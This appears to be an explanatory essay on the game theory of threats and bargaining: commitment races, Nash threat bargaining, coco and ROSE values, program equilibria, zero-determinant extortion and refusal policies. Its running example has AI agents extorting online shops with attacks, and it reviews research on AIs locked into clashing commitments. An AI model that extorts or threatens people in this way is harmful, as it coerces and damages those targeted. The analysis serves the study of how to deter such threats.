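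Inspectable AI delegates could help most here. If Bob can verify that Alice's agent will never make a second demand, he can settle by paying once. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) shows that conditional commitments of this kind can lead to Pareto-efficient outcomes in two- and three-person games. In practice, the promise has to cover the ability to attack, not just one program, because Alice could deploy a second agent or sell the flaw in Bob's software to someone else.

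Indivisible stakes are the least convincing of Fearon's three explanations, as he says himself. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne in 1870, but the two sides in a dispute can usually add money to a deal, link it to another issue or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. AI delegates could make these draws easier to check, but they would add little else, since most extortion is over money, which can be divided.

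### Two demands for 60

Fearon's commitment problem is that parties can't bind themselves to keep the peace. Parties that can bind themselves may face a different problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches conflict between AI systems, describes in its 2026 agenda on bargaining. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in their demands before they see that the demands clash.

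If the resource is worth 100 and a clash destroys all of it, the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first.

| | Bob's agent locks in 60 | Bob's agent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's agent locks in 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Alice's agent stays flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is again a game of Chicken. Unlike in the blackmail table, both sides make demands, so they can end up in conflict even if neither is wrong about the payoffs.

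Weak commitments do not remove the danger of disagreement. Vincent Crawford showed this in 1982 with a model in which two bargainers try to commit themselves, but each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises his finding that disagreement can occur and that, if large losses from backing down are unlikely, *every* equilibrium involves some chance of it.

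In a simplified example, an attempt to lock in 60 succeeds with probability 0.1, and an agent whose attempt fails can still compromise. If Bob's agent doesn't try, Alice's agent gets 51 on average by trying and 50 by not trying. If Bob's agent does try, Alice's gets 49.5 by trying and 49 by not trying. Each agent therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does, but one time in a hundred both attempts succeed and both sides get nothing. If attempts succeeded half the time, an agent would do better not to try against an opponent that was certain to, and one side holding back could prevent the clash.

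Agents can also be under pressure to commit early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments they have learned about, whatever the history behind them, so each has an incentive to commit before the others do. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment while still free to adapt, regardless of which committed earlier in clock time. This incentive pushes agents to commit while they still know too little about each other and about bargaining.

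Kokotajlo's main example involves two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. Both count demanding more than a fair share as bullying, but they use different formulas to calculate fair shares. They meet years later and end up in a war that neither wanted. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in its 2019 research agenda on AI and conflict, suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other refuses a specified split. In the table above, an even split would give each side 50, which is better than the 48 each can expect if both randomise in equilibrium. The Foundation acknowledges that this fails if the two sides calculate the split differently, as the AIs do in Kokotajlo's example.

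Kokotajlo argues that AIs could fight over incompatible commitments even if people rarely do. Software makes drastic commitments much easier, he says, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. He adds that costly fights do happen among people, especially where no authority restrains them. None of this shows how common races to commit would be, and he describes his claims as strong but weakly held. Committing first also helps only if others give way, so there would be no point in racing against agents with a firm policy of refusing.

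### Why the equilibrium assumption matters

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) tries to describe more exactly how capable AIs could end up in this position. Each agent eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure that determines its demands and what it will do if there is no deal. The program can respond to information about the other agent's program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

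The model has two phases. The first lasts until both agents know which program the other has chosen. During it, each agent can commit partly or fully, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. In the second phase, the programs report their demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each follows its plan for disagreement, which may mean conflict or leaving the resource alone.

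DiGiovanni assumes all commitments are fully credible and nobody has private information, which removes Fearon's two main explanations for conflict. But he does not assume the agents reach an equilibrium. Two locked-in demands for 60 are not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could have had 40 by staying flexible. An analyst who considers only equilibria in which neither agent randomises will therefore predict no waste. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each locks in with probability 0.2, so they clash one time in 25 and the expected waste is only 4.

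Without the assumption, the waste depends on what each agent believes. An agent expects to do better by locking in if it thinks the other is less than 20 per cent likely to do the same. If both agents put the chance at 10 per cent, both lock in and they lose the whole 100.

DiGiovanni's follow-up essay, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, explains why the two sides might not want to find out more before they choose, even if doing so could help them avoid this. Suppose Bob's agent can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. Alice then has a reason to write a program that demands more from any agent that looked first, because an agent that looks is probably willing to adapt. If her program demands 80 from such agents, Bob is certain to get 20 if his agent looks. If he locks in a demand for 60 without looking, he gets 60 if her program accepts and nothing if it doesn't. He can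 therefore expect to get more by not looking if he thinks the chance that her program will accept is above one in three.

Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but Alice would have the same reason to demand more from it. Even if the two agents share a theory of rational choice, they may understand the dispute differently or have different evidence about each other, so they can't count on reaching the same conclusion.

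Critics of this view can cite formal results in which rational players learn to play an equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new dispute with higher stakes, especially if the other agent has since revised its expectations. This answer is convincing for a rare confrontation between powerful systems, but much less so for thousands of similar demands on online shops, where agents could observe how often demands clash and adjust. DiGiovanni does not claim that clashes are inevitable, and his argument includes no estimate of how often they would occur.

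The assumption also affects which remedies look worthwhile. If agents reliably reach an equilibrium, the task is to steer them towards a good one. If they may not, it is also worth limiting the damage when demands clash. For example, a reader commenting on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposed graduated punishments in place of all-out conflict. Under the reader's rule, two agents that each insist on 51 end up with 47 each and waste 6. By the same formula, two that insist on 60 end up with 20 each and waste 60. (Safe Pareto improvements, a more general approach to limiting the damage, come later.)

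### Losses without an attack

So far, waste has meant the damage done when someone carries out a threat. But threats also destroy value in other ways, often without being carried out.

*Resistance* uses up resources even when it is sensible. Suppose Bob refuses to pay and spends 30 on emergency hosting, which cuts his loss from the attack from 100 to 60. He loses 90 in total instead of 100, but with Alice's loss of 20, the two still lose 110 between them. Parties may also lose more by resisting than the dispute itself is worth to them. Fearon notes that a small state may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue.

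*Guarding and arming* use up resources before any dispute begins. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list "costs of peace" as a fourth explanation for war, alongside Fearon's three. If peace requires both sides to keep paying for weapons, fighting may look cheaper. In the private-information example, Bob expects to lose 32, so he would pay up to 32 for complete protection. But the threat destroys only 16 on average, and the other 16 goes to Alice. Protection can therefore be worth buying for Bob even if it costs more than the waste it prevents.

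*Avoided trade* leaves even less evidence. If selling online would bring Bob 30 but expose him to an expected loss of 32, he stays offline and forgoes the 30, although nobody has threatened him.

*Inefficient payment* occurs when the target hands over something worth more to it than to the threatener. Suppose Alice demands Bob's customer records, which are worth 70 to him and 40 to her. He gives them up to avoid an attack in which he would lose 100. Bob loses 70 and Alice gains 40, so 30 is wasted even though she never attacks.

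The table adds up such losses for 100 imaginary firms. Threateners approach 50 of them under the same terms as in the private-information example, so 20 refuse and 30 pay. Another 30 firms have bought complete protection, and the last 20 have stayed offline because protection would cost them too much.

| Source of loss | Number | Loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on firms that refuse, including their resistance | 20 | 40 | 800 |
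| Payment in data worth 40 to the firm and 25 to the threatener | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Tools bought to make the threats | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Protection | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Online trade given up | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| **All losses** | | | **2,700** |

Counting only the carried-out threats gives 800, less than a third of the total. That proportion depends on the invented figures, but any such count leaves out the other four rows.

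The number of attacks can fall while the total loss rises. Suppose every firm can now buy complete protection for 30. The 50 threatened firms buy it, because 30 is less than the 32 they expected to lose. The 20 offline firms would gain nothing by going online, because protection would cost as much as they could earn there. The attacks stop, but the total loss rises from 2,700 to 3,000.

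## Which settlements are stable when one side can do harm?

If Alice is certain to attack after a refusal, both sides prefer any payment below 100 to the attack. Nothing so far determines which of these payments Bob would make. A settlement is *stable* if no party can do better by departing from it, given how the others would respond. Bargaining theories apply this idea differently, and for the same attack, Bob's payment ranges from nothing to nearly 100 depending on the theory.

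### Choosing the fallback

The mathematician John Nash first solved a simpler problem, in which the disagreement point is fixed. His solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over that point. With transferable utility, both players gain the same amount.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where the players can threaten each other. Each player first declares what it will do if talks fail. These two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the players then bargain from there as before. An earlier version written for RAND under the same title (Nash 1950) had already described two ways to derive such a solution, one from general properties that a solution should have and the other from a model of the negotiation itself.

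Suppose the disagreement point gives Alice *a* and Bob *b*, and the best total they can reach together is *s*. Settling gains them *s* − *a* − *b*, of which each gets half. Alice therefore ends up with

*a* + ½(*s* − *a* − *b*) = ½*s* + ½(*a* − *b*),

and Bob with ½*s* − ½(*a* − *b*). Since neither can change *s*, Alice wants a threat that makes *a* − *b* as large as possible, while Bob wants to make it as small as possible. Alice is willing to hurt herself if it hurts Bob more.

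In the running example, the best total is 0. If Alice threatens to attack, the difference is −20 − (−100) = 80. If she threatens nothing, it is 0. So she threatens to attack, Bob pays her 40, and nothing is destroyed. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) explains the same formula as a midpoint. Alice won't accept less than −20 and Bob won't accept less than −100, so the possible agreements run from (−20, 20) to (100, −100). The midpoint is (40, −40).

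Now suppose Bob can also strike back, spending 10 to cost Alice 60. The table shows Alice's payoff minus Bob's if talks fail.

| | Bob strikes | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice attacks** | 30 | 80 |
| **Alice does nothing** | −50 | 0 |

Whatever the other does, Alice raises the difference by attacking and Bob lowers it by striking. Both therefore threaten to use their weapons, the difference is 30, and Bob pays 15. His weapon saves him 25 without being fired. But real bargaining can fail, and if it did here, the two would destroy 190 between them with his weapon, instead of 120 without it.

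The theory also works when utility is not transferable. Suppose Bob can give Alice only customer records, not money, and each unit of value he gives up is worth 4/7 of a unit to her. With the attack as the fallback, the product of their gains is largest when Bob gives up 32.5 units and Alice receives about 18.6. She gets less than half of what she would get if Bob could pay in money, and about 14 units are wasted.

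### A total and a difference

Adam and Ehud Kalai arrived at the formula for transferable utility independently, and published it in 2013 as the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive". *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014), which compares it with another solution, describes how it splits a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus, so whatever one gains the other loses. The attack, for example, splits up as

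(−20, −100) = (−60, −60) + (40, −40).

The players take the best result in the cooperative part, here 0 each. To this they add the *minimax value* of the competitive part, which is the most Alice can guarantee herself there however Bob plays. They then choose the actions that give the best total, and one pays the other enough for each to receive their value. For two players, a computer can find the answer quickly even in large games, so two software agents could calculate the payment without haggling.

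Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, contrast this with an older measure of bargaining power, which uses only what each player can guarantee on their own. Alice can guarantee herself 0 by doing nothing, and she can hold Bob down to −100 by attacking. The older measure would have Bob pay her 50, however much she lost by attacking, because it credits her with both actions even though she can't take both at once. Using the difference between their payoffs corrects this. If Alice lost 50 by attacking instead of 20, the payment would fall from 40 to 25, and if she lost 100, it would fall to zero.

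But the coco value counts threats that a rational player would not carry out. Kohlberg and Neyman give a small game in which one player can walk away and leave both with nothing. Walking away is never that player's best move, and in equilibrium that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The coco value gives each player 3, because the one who can walk away receives a side payment of 2 for having that power. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that in a cooperative process such a threat "cannot be ignored". This is reasonable if the player can make a binding commitment to walk away. Without one, the threat has the same credibility problem that Ellsberg found in blackmail.

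Later work has tried to make the threats easier to justify. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), Abreu and Pearce develop a suggestion by Nash about why players would choose his solution over other equilibria. They also extend the argument to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is then much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off game.

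### Several targets, several threateners

With more than two parties, it matters who joins whom. Kohlberg and Neyman consider each possible coalition playing against everyone else. The coalition's *threat power* is the largest margin by which it can guarantee that its total payoff exceeds the others' total. *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) studies any assignment of numbers to coalitions in which each coalition's number is the negative of its opponents' number. A player's value is the average threat power of the coalitions that include the player, taken first within each coalition size and then across the sizes.

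Suppose Alice can also attack Carol, who would lose 100 as well. If Alice can attack each of them separately, losing 20 per attack, her threat power alone is 2 × 80 = 160. With either Bob or Carol it is 80, because the pair can attack the remaining person. The best total for all three together is 0. Alice's value is (160 + 80 + 0)/3 = 80, so Bob and Carol each pay 40, the same amount Bob paid before.

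Now suppose Alice instead has a cheaper weapon, which costs 20 in all and always hits both targets. Her threat power when she acts alone rises to 200 − 20 = 180. But an alliance of Alice and Bob can no longer hurt Carol without hurting Bob, so its threat power is 0. Alice's value falls to (180 + 0 + 0)/3 = 60, or 30 from each target, so she is better off with the more precise weapon despite its higher cost.

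Kohlberg and Neyman find a similar effect in a model of bribery. An official who can approve or refuse each of many projects separately can expect half of their profits, while one who must approve or refuse them all together can expect about a quarter.

In the same model, if two officials must both approve the projects, either can do harm by blocking them, and together they take 5/12 of the output. If one approval is enough, blocking requires both officials, and they take only 1/12. When many officials must all approve, they take nearly everything. By this measure, a target loses more as more parties gain the power to hurt it alone, which is a reason to worry about tools that make attacks easier.

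These figures rest on assumptions about what a solution should look like. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that only one value satisfies five conditions, among them that the players reach the highest total payoff and that identical players get the same amount. Their new condition, *balanced threats*, requires every player to get 0 if every coalition, including the one that contains everybody, has zero threat power. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) uses a similar argument to single out a value for games that move from one state to another. Such proofs show which solution fits the conditions, but not that Alice and Bob would accept it. A mediator who adopted it would also be paying Alice for her power to do harm.

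### Giving pure threats no weight

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2022) objects that the coco value rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If someone gains a way to harm another person at no cost to themselves, and the other person would pay $1,000 to avoid it, they can demand $500 without doing the harm. In the example, Alice would pay up to 40 for the means of attack if Bob couldn't answer, and Bob would pay up to 25 for the means to strike back. These purchases add to what the two spend on arming, even if they always settle.

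Avoiding this means giving up one of the conditions that lead to the coco value. Diffractor drops the condition that a player should never lose by gaining an extra option. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel has an advantage. If the car gets a steering wheel, the other driver has a reason to demand that the first driver swerve sometimes. Similarly, Bob might pay someone who can't avoid harming him, for example by covering the repair of a faulty machine that would otherwise go off. It doesn't follow that he should pay someone who could simply choose not to harm him.

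Under Diffractor's first alternative, players fall back on a *correlated equilibrium* if talks fail. In this equilibrium, a shared signal, like a traffic light, recommends a move to each player, and no player gains by ignoring it while the others obey. Players who settle still split the gains equally. Alice would not attack if talks failed, since attacking would leave her 20 worse off, so Bob owes her nothing.

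Diffractor acknowledges two difficulties. A game can have many correlated equilibria, and the players would have to bargain over which to use. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a coalition could expect, because that depends on whether the outsiders cooperate with each other.

A reader of the post also objected that players would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. If Alice's agent first changes its goals in the way Miller and colleagues describe, attacking becomes its equilibrium behaviour, and Bob again pays 40.

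Small differences in preferences can have large effects, even when nobody has changed those preferences deliberately. If the attack cost Alice 1, she would not carry it out and Bob would pay nothing. If she enjoyed it enough to gain 1, she would attack if they failed to agree, and Bob would pay 50.5.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's fuller proposal, also from 2022, is the *ROSE value*, for "random-order surplus extraction". An imagined coin toss gives one of the two players the initiative. That player commits to a move, assuming that the other will respond in whatever way is best for themselves. The player with the initiative can then offer the other just enough to make them choose the response that is best for the two of them together, and keeps the rest.

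In symbols, suppose Alice commits to a move *x*. Let *t*(*x*) be the best total the two can reach once she has made that move, and *m*(*x*) the most Bob could get for himself. Alice can keep *t*(*x*) − *m*(*x*). Let *E*<sub>A</sub> be the largest such amount over all her moves, and *E*<sub>B</sub> the corresponding amount for Bob. When Bob has the initiative, Alice gets what remains of the best total, which is *s* − *E*<sub>B</sub>. Averaging over the coin toss, her ROSE value is

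½*s* + ½(*E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>B</sub>).

This has the same form as the coco value, but it uses the surplus each side can extract instead of the damage each can do. If Alice commits to attacking, the best total is −120 and the most Bob can get is −100, which leaves her with −20. If she does nothing, she keeps 0. Both *E*<sub>A</sub> and *E*<sub>B</sub> are therefore 0, and Bob pays nothing.

Diffractor proves a general version of this result. Suppose each player gets buttons that destroy the others' utility, whatever anyone else does. The ROSE values stay the same, however powerful the buttons are. They also change smoothly with preferences. If Alice gained 1 from attacking, her ROSE value would be 1, just enough to compensate her for not attacking Bob.

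But this resistance has a drawback, which is easiest to see in the case of the host. Hosting Bob's shop costs Alice 20 and is worth 100 to him, so they have a gain of 80 to share compared with the shop being offline.

| Solution | Bob pays Alice not to attack | Bob pays Alice to host |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 40 | 60 |
| Equilibrium as the fallback | 0 | 60 |
| ROSE value | 0 | 20 |

Under the ROSE value, Alice only recovers her costs and Bob keeps the whole gain, because no player can get more than the best they could have had in the game without side payments, and Alice's best without payment is not to host. Someone who can help others greatly at a small cost therefore has little reason to offer. If the agents treat the price as part of the game, so that Alice hosts only at a price they both name, the ROSE value splits the gain evenly and Bob pays 60. The split therefore depends on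 which moves the game is defined to include.

That dependence matters for threats as well. The buttons in Diffractor's theorem do the same damage whatever the target does, whereas a blackmailer's threat depends on the target's response. Suppose Bob can pay Alice 40, and Alice can commit her agent to attack unless he does. If she commits, the best total is 0 and the most Bob can get is −40, so *E*<sub>A</sub> is 40. The coin toss halves this, and Bob pays 20. Increasing the harm from 100 to 1,000 would leave that figure unchanged but raise the coco payment from 40 to 490. However, even with the harm at 100, Alice could demand 99 instead, and the ROSE value would then give her 49.5, more than the coco value does.

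Diffractor concedes that conditional threats are still rewarded, though in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them and not to the harm. A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor has not proved that the extension to games without transferable utility always has a solution. The proof that the ROSE value is the only solution with certain attractive properties covers only the special case in which one of the two players can do nothing except pay. The ROSE value is best seen as an unfinished proposal for a norm that removes the reward for unconditional destruction but doesn't solve the problem of extortion.

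### Programs that read each other

Nash's theory assumes that the players can bind themselves to their threats. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a setting in which software could bind them. Each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player would do better by submitting a different one.

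His best-known example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Then both cooperate. If one player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect, so neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once.

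Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem* for program equilibria. Players can reach almost any outcome in a program equilibrium, as long as each gets at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves if the others tried to minimize it. In the running example, Alice can guarantee herself 0 by not attacking, while Bob can't guarantee himself more than −100 because Alice can always attack. Suitable pairs of programs can sustain each of the four outcomes below.

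| What the programs do | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays nothing, Alice doesn't attack | 0 | 0 |
| Bob pays 40, Alice doesn't attack | 40 | −40 |
| Bob pays 99, Alice doesn't attack | 99 | −99 |
| Bob pays 30, Alice attacks half the time | 20 | −80 |

In the last row, Bob's program pays 30 if it recognises Alice's program and nothing otherwise. Alice's program attacks half the time if it recognises Bob's and always otherwise. If Bob switched programs, he would lose at least 100 instead of 80. If Alice switched, she would get no payment, so she could do no better than 0. Neither will switch, although both would prefer a payment of 30 and no attack.

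Readable programs can therefore support peace, extortion and pointless destruction equally well. Checking whether a threat is credible doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, because a submitted program is a binding commitment. Two programs that each calculate the coco value would settle on 40, and two that never pay and never attack would settle on 0. The choice between these settlements has to come from outside the theory, for example from a shared convention.

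Failing to agree on a convention could be expensive. If Alice submits the program for the second row of the table and Bob submits the one for the first, neither recognises the other. Bob pays nothing, Alice attacks, and they lose 120 between them. Even two people who wanted the same outcome could end up there if one of them had named a variable differently. Later researchers designed programs that look for a proof of how the other will behave, or that simulate it, so that the code need not match exactly. That makes cooperation more robust, but it doesn't settle whose terms the programs should follow, and an agent that commits early to its own terms may start a commitment race. (Programs that can renegotiate after a clash are one way to limit the damage, which is a matter for the design of delegates.)

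### Extortion in repeated play

Players who meet repeatedly can react to each other's past behaviour without reading any code. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like Alice's reputation, fails if everyone knows which round is the last and becomes possible if they don't, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. But a folk theorem applies here too, and *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* notes that in most of the resulting equilibria one player earns more than the other.

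In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered simple strategies with which one player can enforce such an inequality single-handedly. These *zero-determinant* strategies look only at the previous round, yet they fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs. For the extortionate ones, the relation is

*s*<sub>X</sub> − *P* = χ(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − *P*).

The *extortion factor* χ is the extortioner's gain over mutual defection divided by the opponent's, or (*s*<sub>X</sub> − *P*)/(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − *P*), where *s*<sub>X</sub> is the extortioner's average payoff, *s*<sub>Y</sub> is the opponent's, and *P* is what each gets when both defect. When χ = 1, both gain equally. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* identifies this case with tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

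Under the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with the following probabilities.

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
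| Both defected | 0 |

An opponent who always cooperates gets about 1.91 per round, while the extortioner gets about 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both players get 1, the score for mutual defection. Compared with that, cooperation gains the opponent 0.91 and the extortioner 2.73. The extortioner's gain above 1 is three times the opponent's whatever the opponent does, so an opponent who cares only about their own score does best by always cooperating.

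Whether this counts as "extortion" depends on the baseline, as it did for the host. The opponent gains compared with mutual defection, which makes the arrangement look like a hard bargain, but loses more than 1 per round compared with mutual cooperation.

The extortioner also needs some kind of commitment to its strategy. Against someone who always cooperates, it could get 5 per round by always defecting, so extortion and unconditional cooperation are not a Nash equilibrium. An extortioner that kept adjusting its strategy to improve its score would abandon the pattern that made the opponent cooperate.

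A computer program can stick to an extortionate strategy, and people do give in to it. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and participants knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may resist unfairness less when they know no person is behind it, or they may conclude that protesting won't change what a machine does, but the result doesn't separate these explanations.

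Extortion does much worse when successful strategies spread and meet their own copies. When two extortioners with χ = 3 meet, both payoff relations can hold only if each gets 1. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2013 that *generous* zero-determinant strategies can replace extortionate ones in all but the smallest populations. If the players get less than they would from mutual cooperation, the one using a generous strategy bears the larger share of the shortfall. The table gives the row player's payoff when the generous player's shortfall is twice the opponent's.

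| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.2 |
| **Generous player** | 1.4 | 3 |

Although the extortioner gets 2.2 and the generous player 1.4 when the two meet, the generous strategy earns more on average in a large population, whatever the mix, because it does better than extortion against either kind of opponent. If successful strategies spread, the extortioners disappear. But in a group of two extortioners and one generous player, where everyone plays everyone else, the extortioners average 1.6 and the generous player 1.4.

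This instability is only partly reassuring about blackmail. Extortioners lose out in Stewart and Plotkin's populations because they keep meeting each other. A threatener that can choose its targets avoids most of these losses. Alice's agent, for example, looks for online shops rather than other blackmailers.

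## Should the target ever give in?

Alice's agent looks for shops that will pay, so whether it threatens Bob depends on what it expects his agent to do. Before anyone threatens him, Bob can fix a *refusal policy*, a rule for how often his agent rejects a given demand. A policy of paying whenever paying is cheaper would expose him to large and repeated demands. If Alice is certain to attack after a refusal and the attack would lose him 100, his agent would pay a demand for 40, but it would also pay a demand for 99, and it would pay again when she came back.

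### How much refusal is enough?

Suppose Alice has bound her agent to attack after any refusal, and Bob's agent refuses with probability *r*. She gains 40 if he pays and loses 20 if he refuses, so a threat gains her on average

40 × (1 − *r*) − 20 × *r* = 40 − 60*r*.

She therefore loses by threatening him if *r* is above 40/60, or 2/3. For a demand *d* and an attack that costs the threatener *c*, the *deterrence condition* is

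*r* > *d*/(*d* + *c*).

The harm to Bob does not appear in it, because his loss does not affect what Alice gains. The table compares three policies for a demand of 40.

| Bob's policy | Alice's average gain per threat | Bob's average loss per threat | Average waste per threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever paying is cheaper | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Refuse two times in three | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Never pay | −20 | 100 | 120 |

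If a policy stops Alice from making threats, Bob loses nothing, however often his agent would have refused. The figures matter for the threats she makes anyway. At a refusal rate of two-thirds, each of those wastes 80 on average. Bob also loses twice as much per threat as he would by paying every time, so the policy is worth having only if it prevents more than half of the threats. Never paying has to prevent more than 60 per cent of them. (Neither policy makes an attack less harmful when it comes, which is the purpose of surrogate goals.)

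Bob's agent has to refuse larger demands more often to deter them. If it refused two-thirds of the time whatever Alice asked for, she could demand 80 and gain about 13 per threat on average. The agent would have to refuse more than four times in five to deter that demand, while a rate just above one in three would deter a demand for 10.

Bob's agent also has to refuse more often if Alice loses less by attacking. If she lost only 1, it would have to refuse about 98 per cent of the time, which is almost the same as never paying. If she lost nothing, any chance of payment would make a threat worthwhile.

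Bluffing has a similar effect. If Alice attacks after only half of all refusals, she loses an average of 10 per refusal, and the required rate rises to 40/50, or 0.8. But Bob's average loss from refusing also falls, from 100 to 50. Once the chance of an attack drops below his critical risk of 0.4, he loses less on average by refusing than by paying, even if he ignores deterrence.

### Giving in some of the time

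The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a probabilistic policy for the ultimatum game in his online novel *Planecrash*. The essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for a sum of $10. Suppose the responder considers $5 each a fair split, but the proposer offers only $4. Always accepting such offers invites more of them, but a responder who always rejects them gets nothing.

When the proposer tries to keep $6 of $10, Yudkowsky's responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would expect $6 × 5/6 = $5, the same as from a fair offer, so the slightly lower probability makes the unfair offer worth less to the proposer than a fair one. The responder still gets about $3.33 on average. If the proposer tries to keep $7, the responder accepts with a probability a little further below 5/7, so the proposer expects slightly less than from trying to keep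 $6.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends this rule to threats. The target works out what the other party would have got by behaving acceptably, then refuses just often enough that the other party expects to get less than that by making the threat. If the other party gets *g* when the target yields, loses *c* when the target refuses, and would have got *f* by behaving acceptably, the target has to refuse with probability above (*g* − *f*)/(*g* + *c*).

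| Case | *g* | *f* | *c* | Refuse more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer keeps 6 out of 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Alice demands 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 2/3 |
| A driver in Chicken commits to going straight | 5 | 2 | 100 | 1/35 |

The last row is Samin's own example. Each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, so tossing a coin for who swerves would give each an average of 2. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin's policy is to swerve about 97 per cent of the time, which loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 for never swerving. Bob has to refuse far more often than this policy refuses to swerve, because Alice loses much less from an attack than a driver loses from a crash.

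The policy requires the target to know the threatener's payoffs. If Bob thinks an attack would cost Alice 20 but it would really cost her 5, a refusal rate of 0.7 still leaves her a profit, because the true threshold is 8/9. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in.

Repeated demands can also defeat a randomised policy. If Bob's agent made a new random draw each time, Alice could delay her attack and ask again. After five demands, the chance that it had refused all of them would be 13 per cent. Ignoring every unfair offer after the first doesn't solve this. Samin points out that a proposer could open by keeping 9 out of 10, which the responder would accept about half the time, and offer an even split after a rejection. The proposer would then average about 7. Samin suggests rejecting all opening offers, explaining the policy, and making one draw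 on the final offer. A reader objected that people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and that the responder often can't tell this from a tactic.

The other side also has to trust that the random draw is honest. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of an employee who told a manager how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating. The employee got an average rating, which meant a 90 per cent chance of staying, then rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager never saw the roll, although the employee had offered to fix the random number in advance in a way the company could check. An AI delegate could do this routinely by publishing an encrypted commitment to its random number before the demand arrives.

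Commenters on that essay pointed out that a flat refusal to take less than half would give the proposer the same incentive. This is true if the proposer knows the rule and agrees on what half is. When unfair offers come from honest mistakes, which no rule can deter, accepting some of the time wastes less than always refusing.

### Why refuse once the threat has arrived?

All these policies require Bob's agent to do something that leaves Bob worse off once deterrence has failed. If Alice is certain to attack when refused, refusing loses him 60 more than paying. *Causal decision theory*, a leading philosophical account of rational choice, compares actions by what they would cause. Bob's agent can't undo a threat that has already been made, so an agent that follows this theory pays.

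Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that the target should refuse. Under their theory, an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer, including how that would change any prediction someone else made by studying the procedure. In their example, a blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if published. She can start a program that publishes it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

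If her predictions are perfect, she blackmails every agent that would pay and no others. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09 per cent of the time. A payer then loses $1,000 for certain and a refuser loses $900 on average, so an agent that follows their theory refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, which is the demand divided by the harm. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which it would pay, presumably a slip for 0.11.) For Bob, the same ratio is 40/100, so he should never pay if a refuser would get fewer than 40 per cent of the threats that a payer gets.

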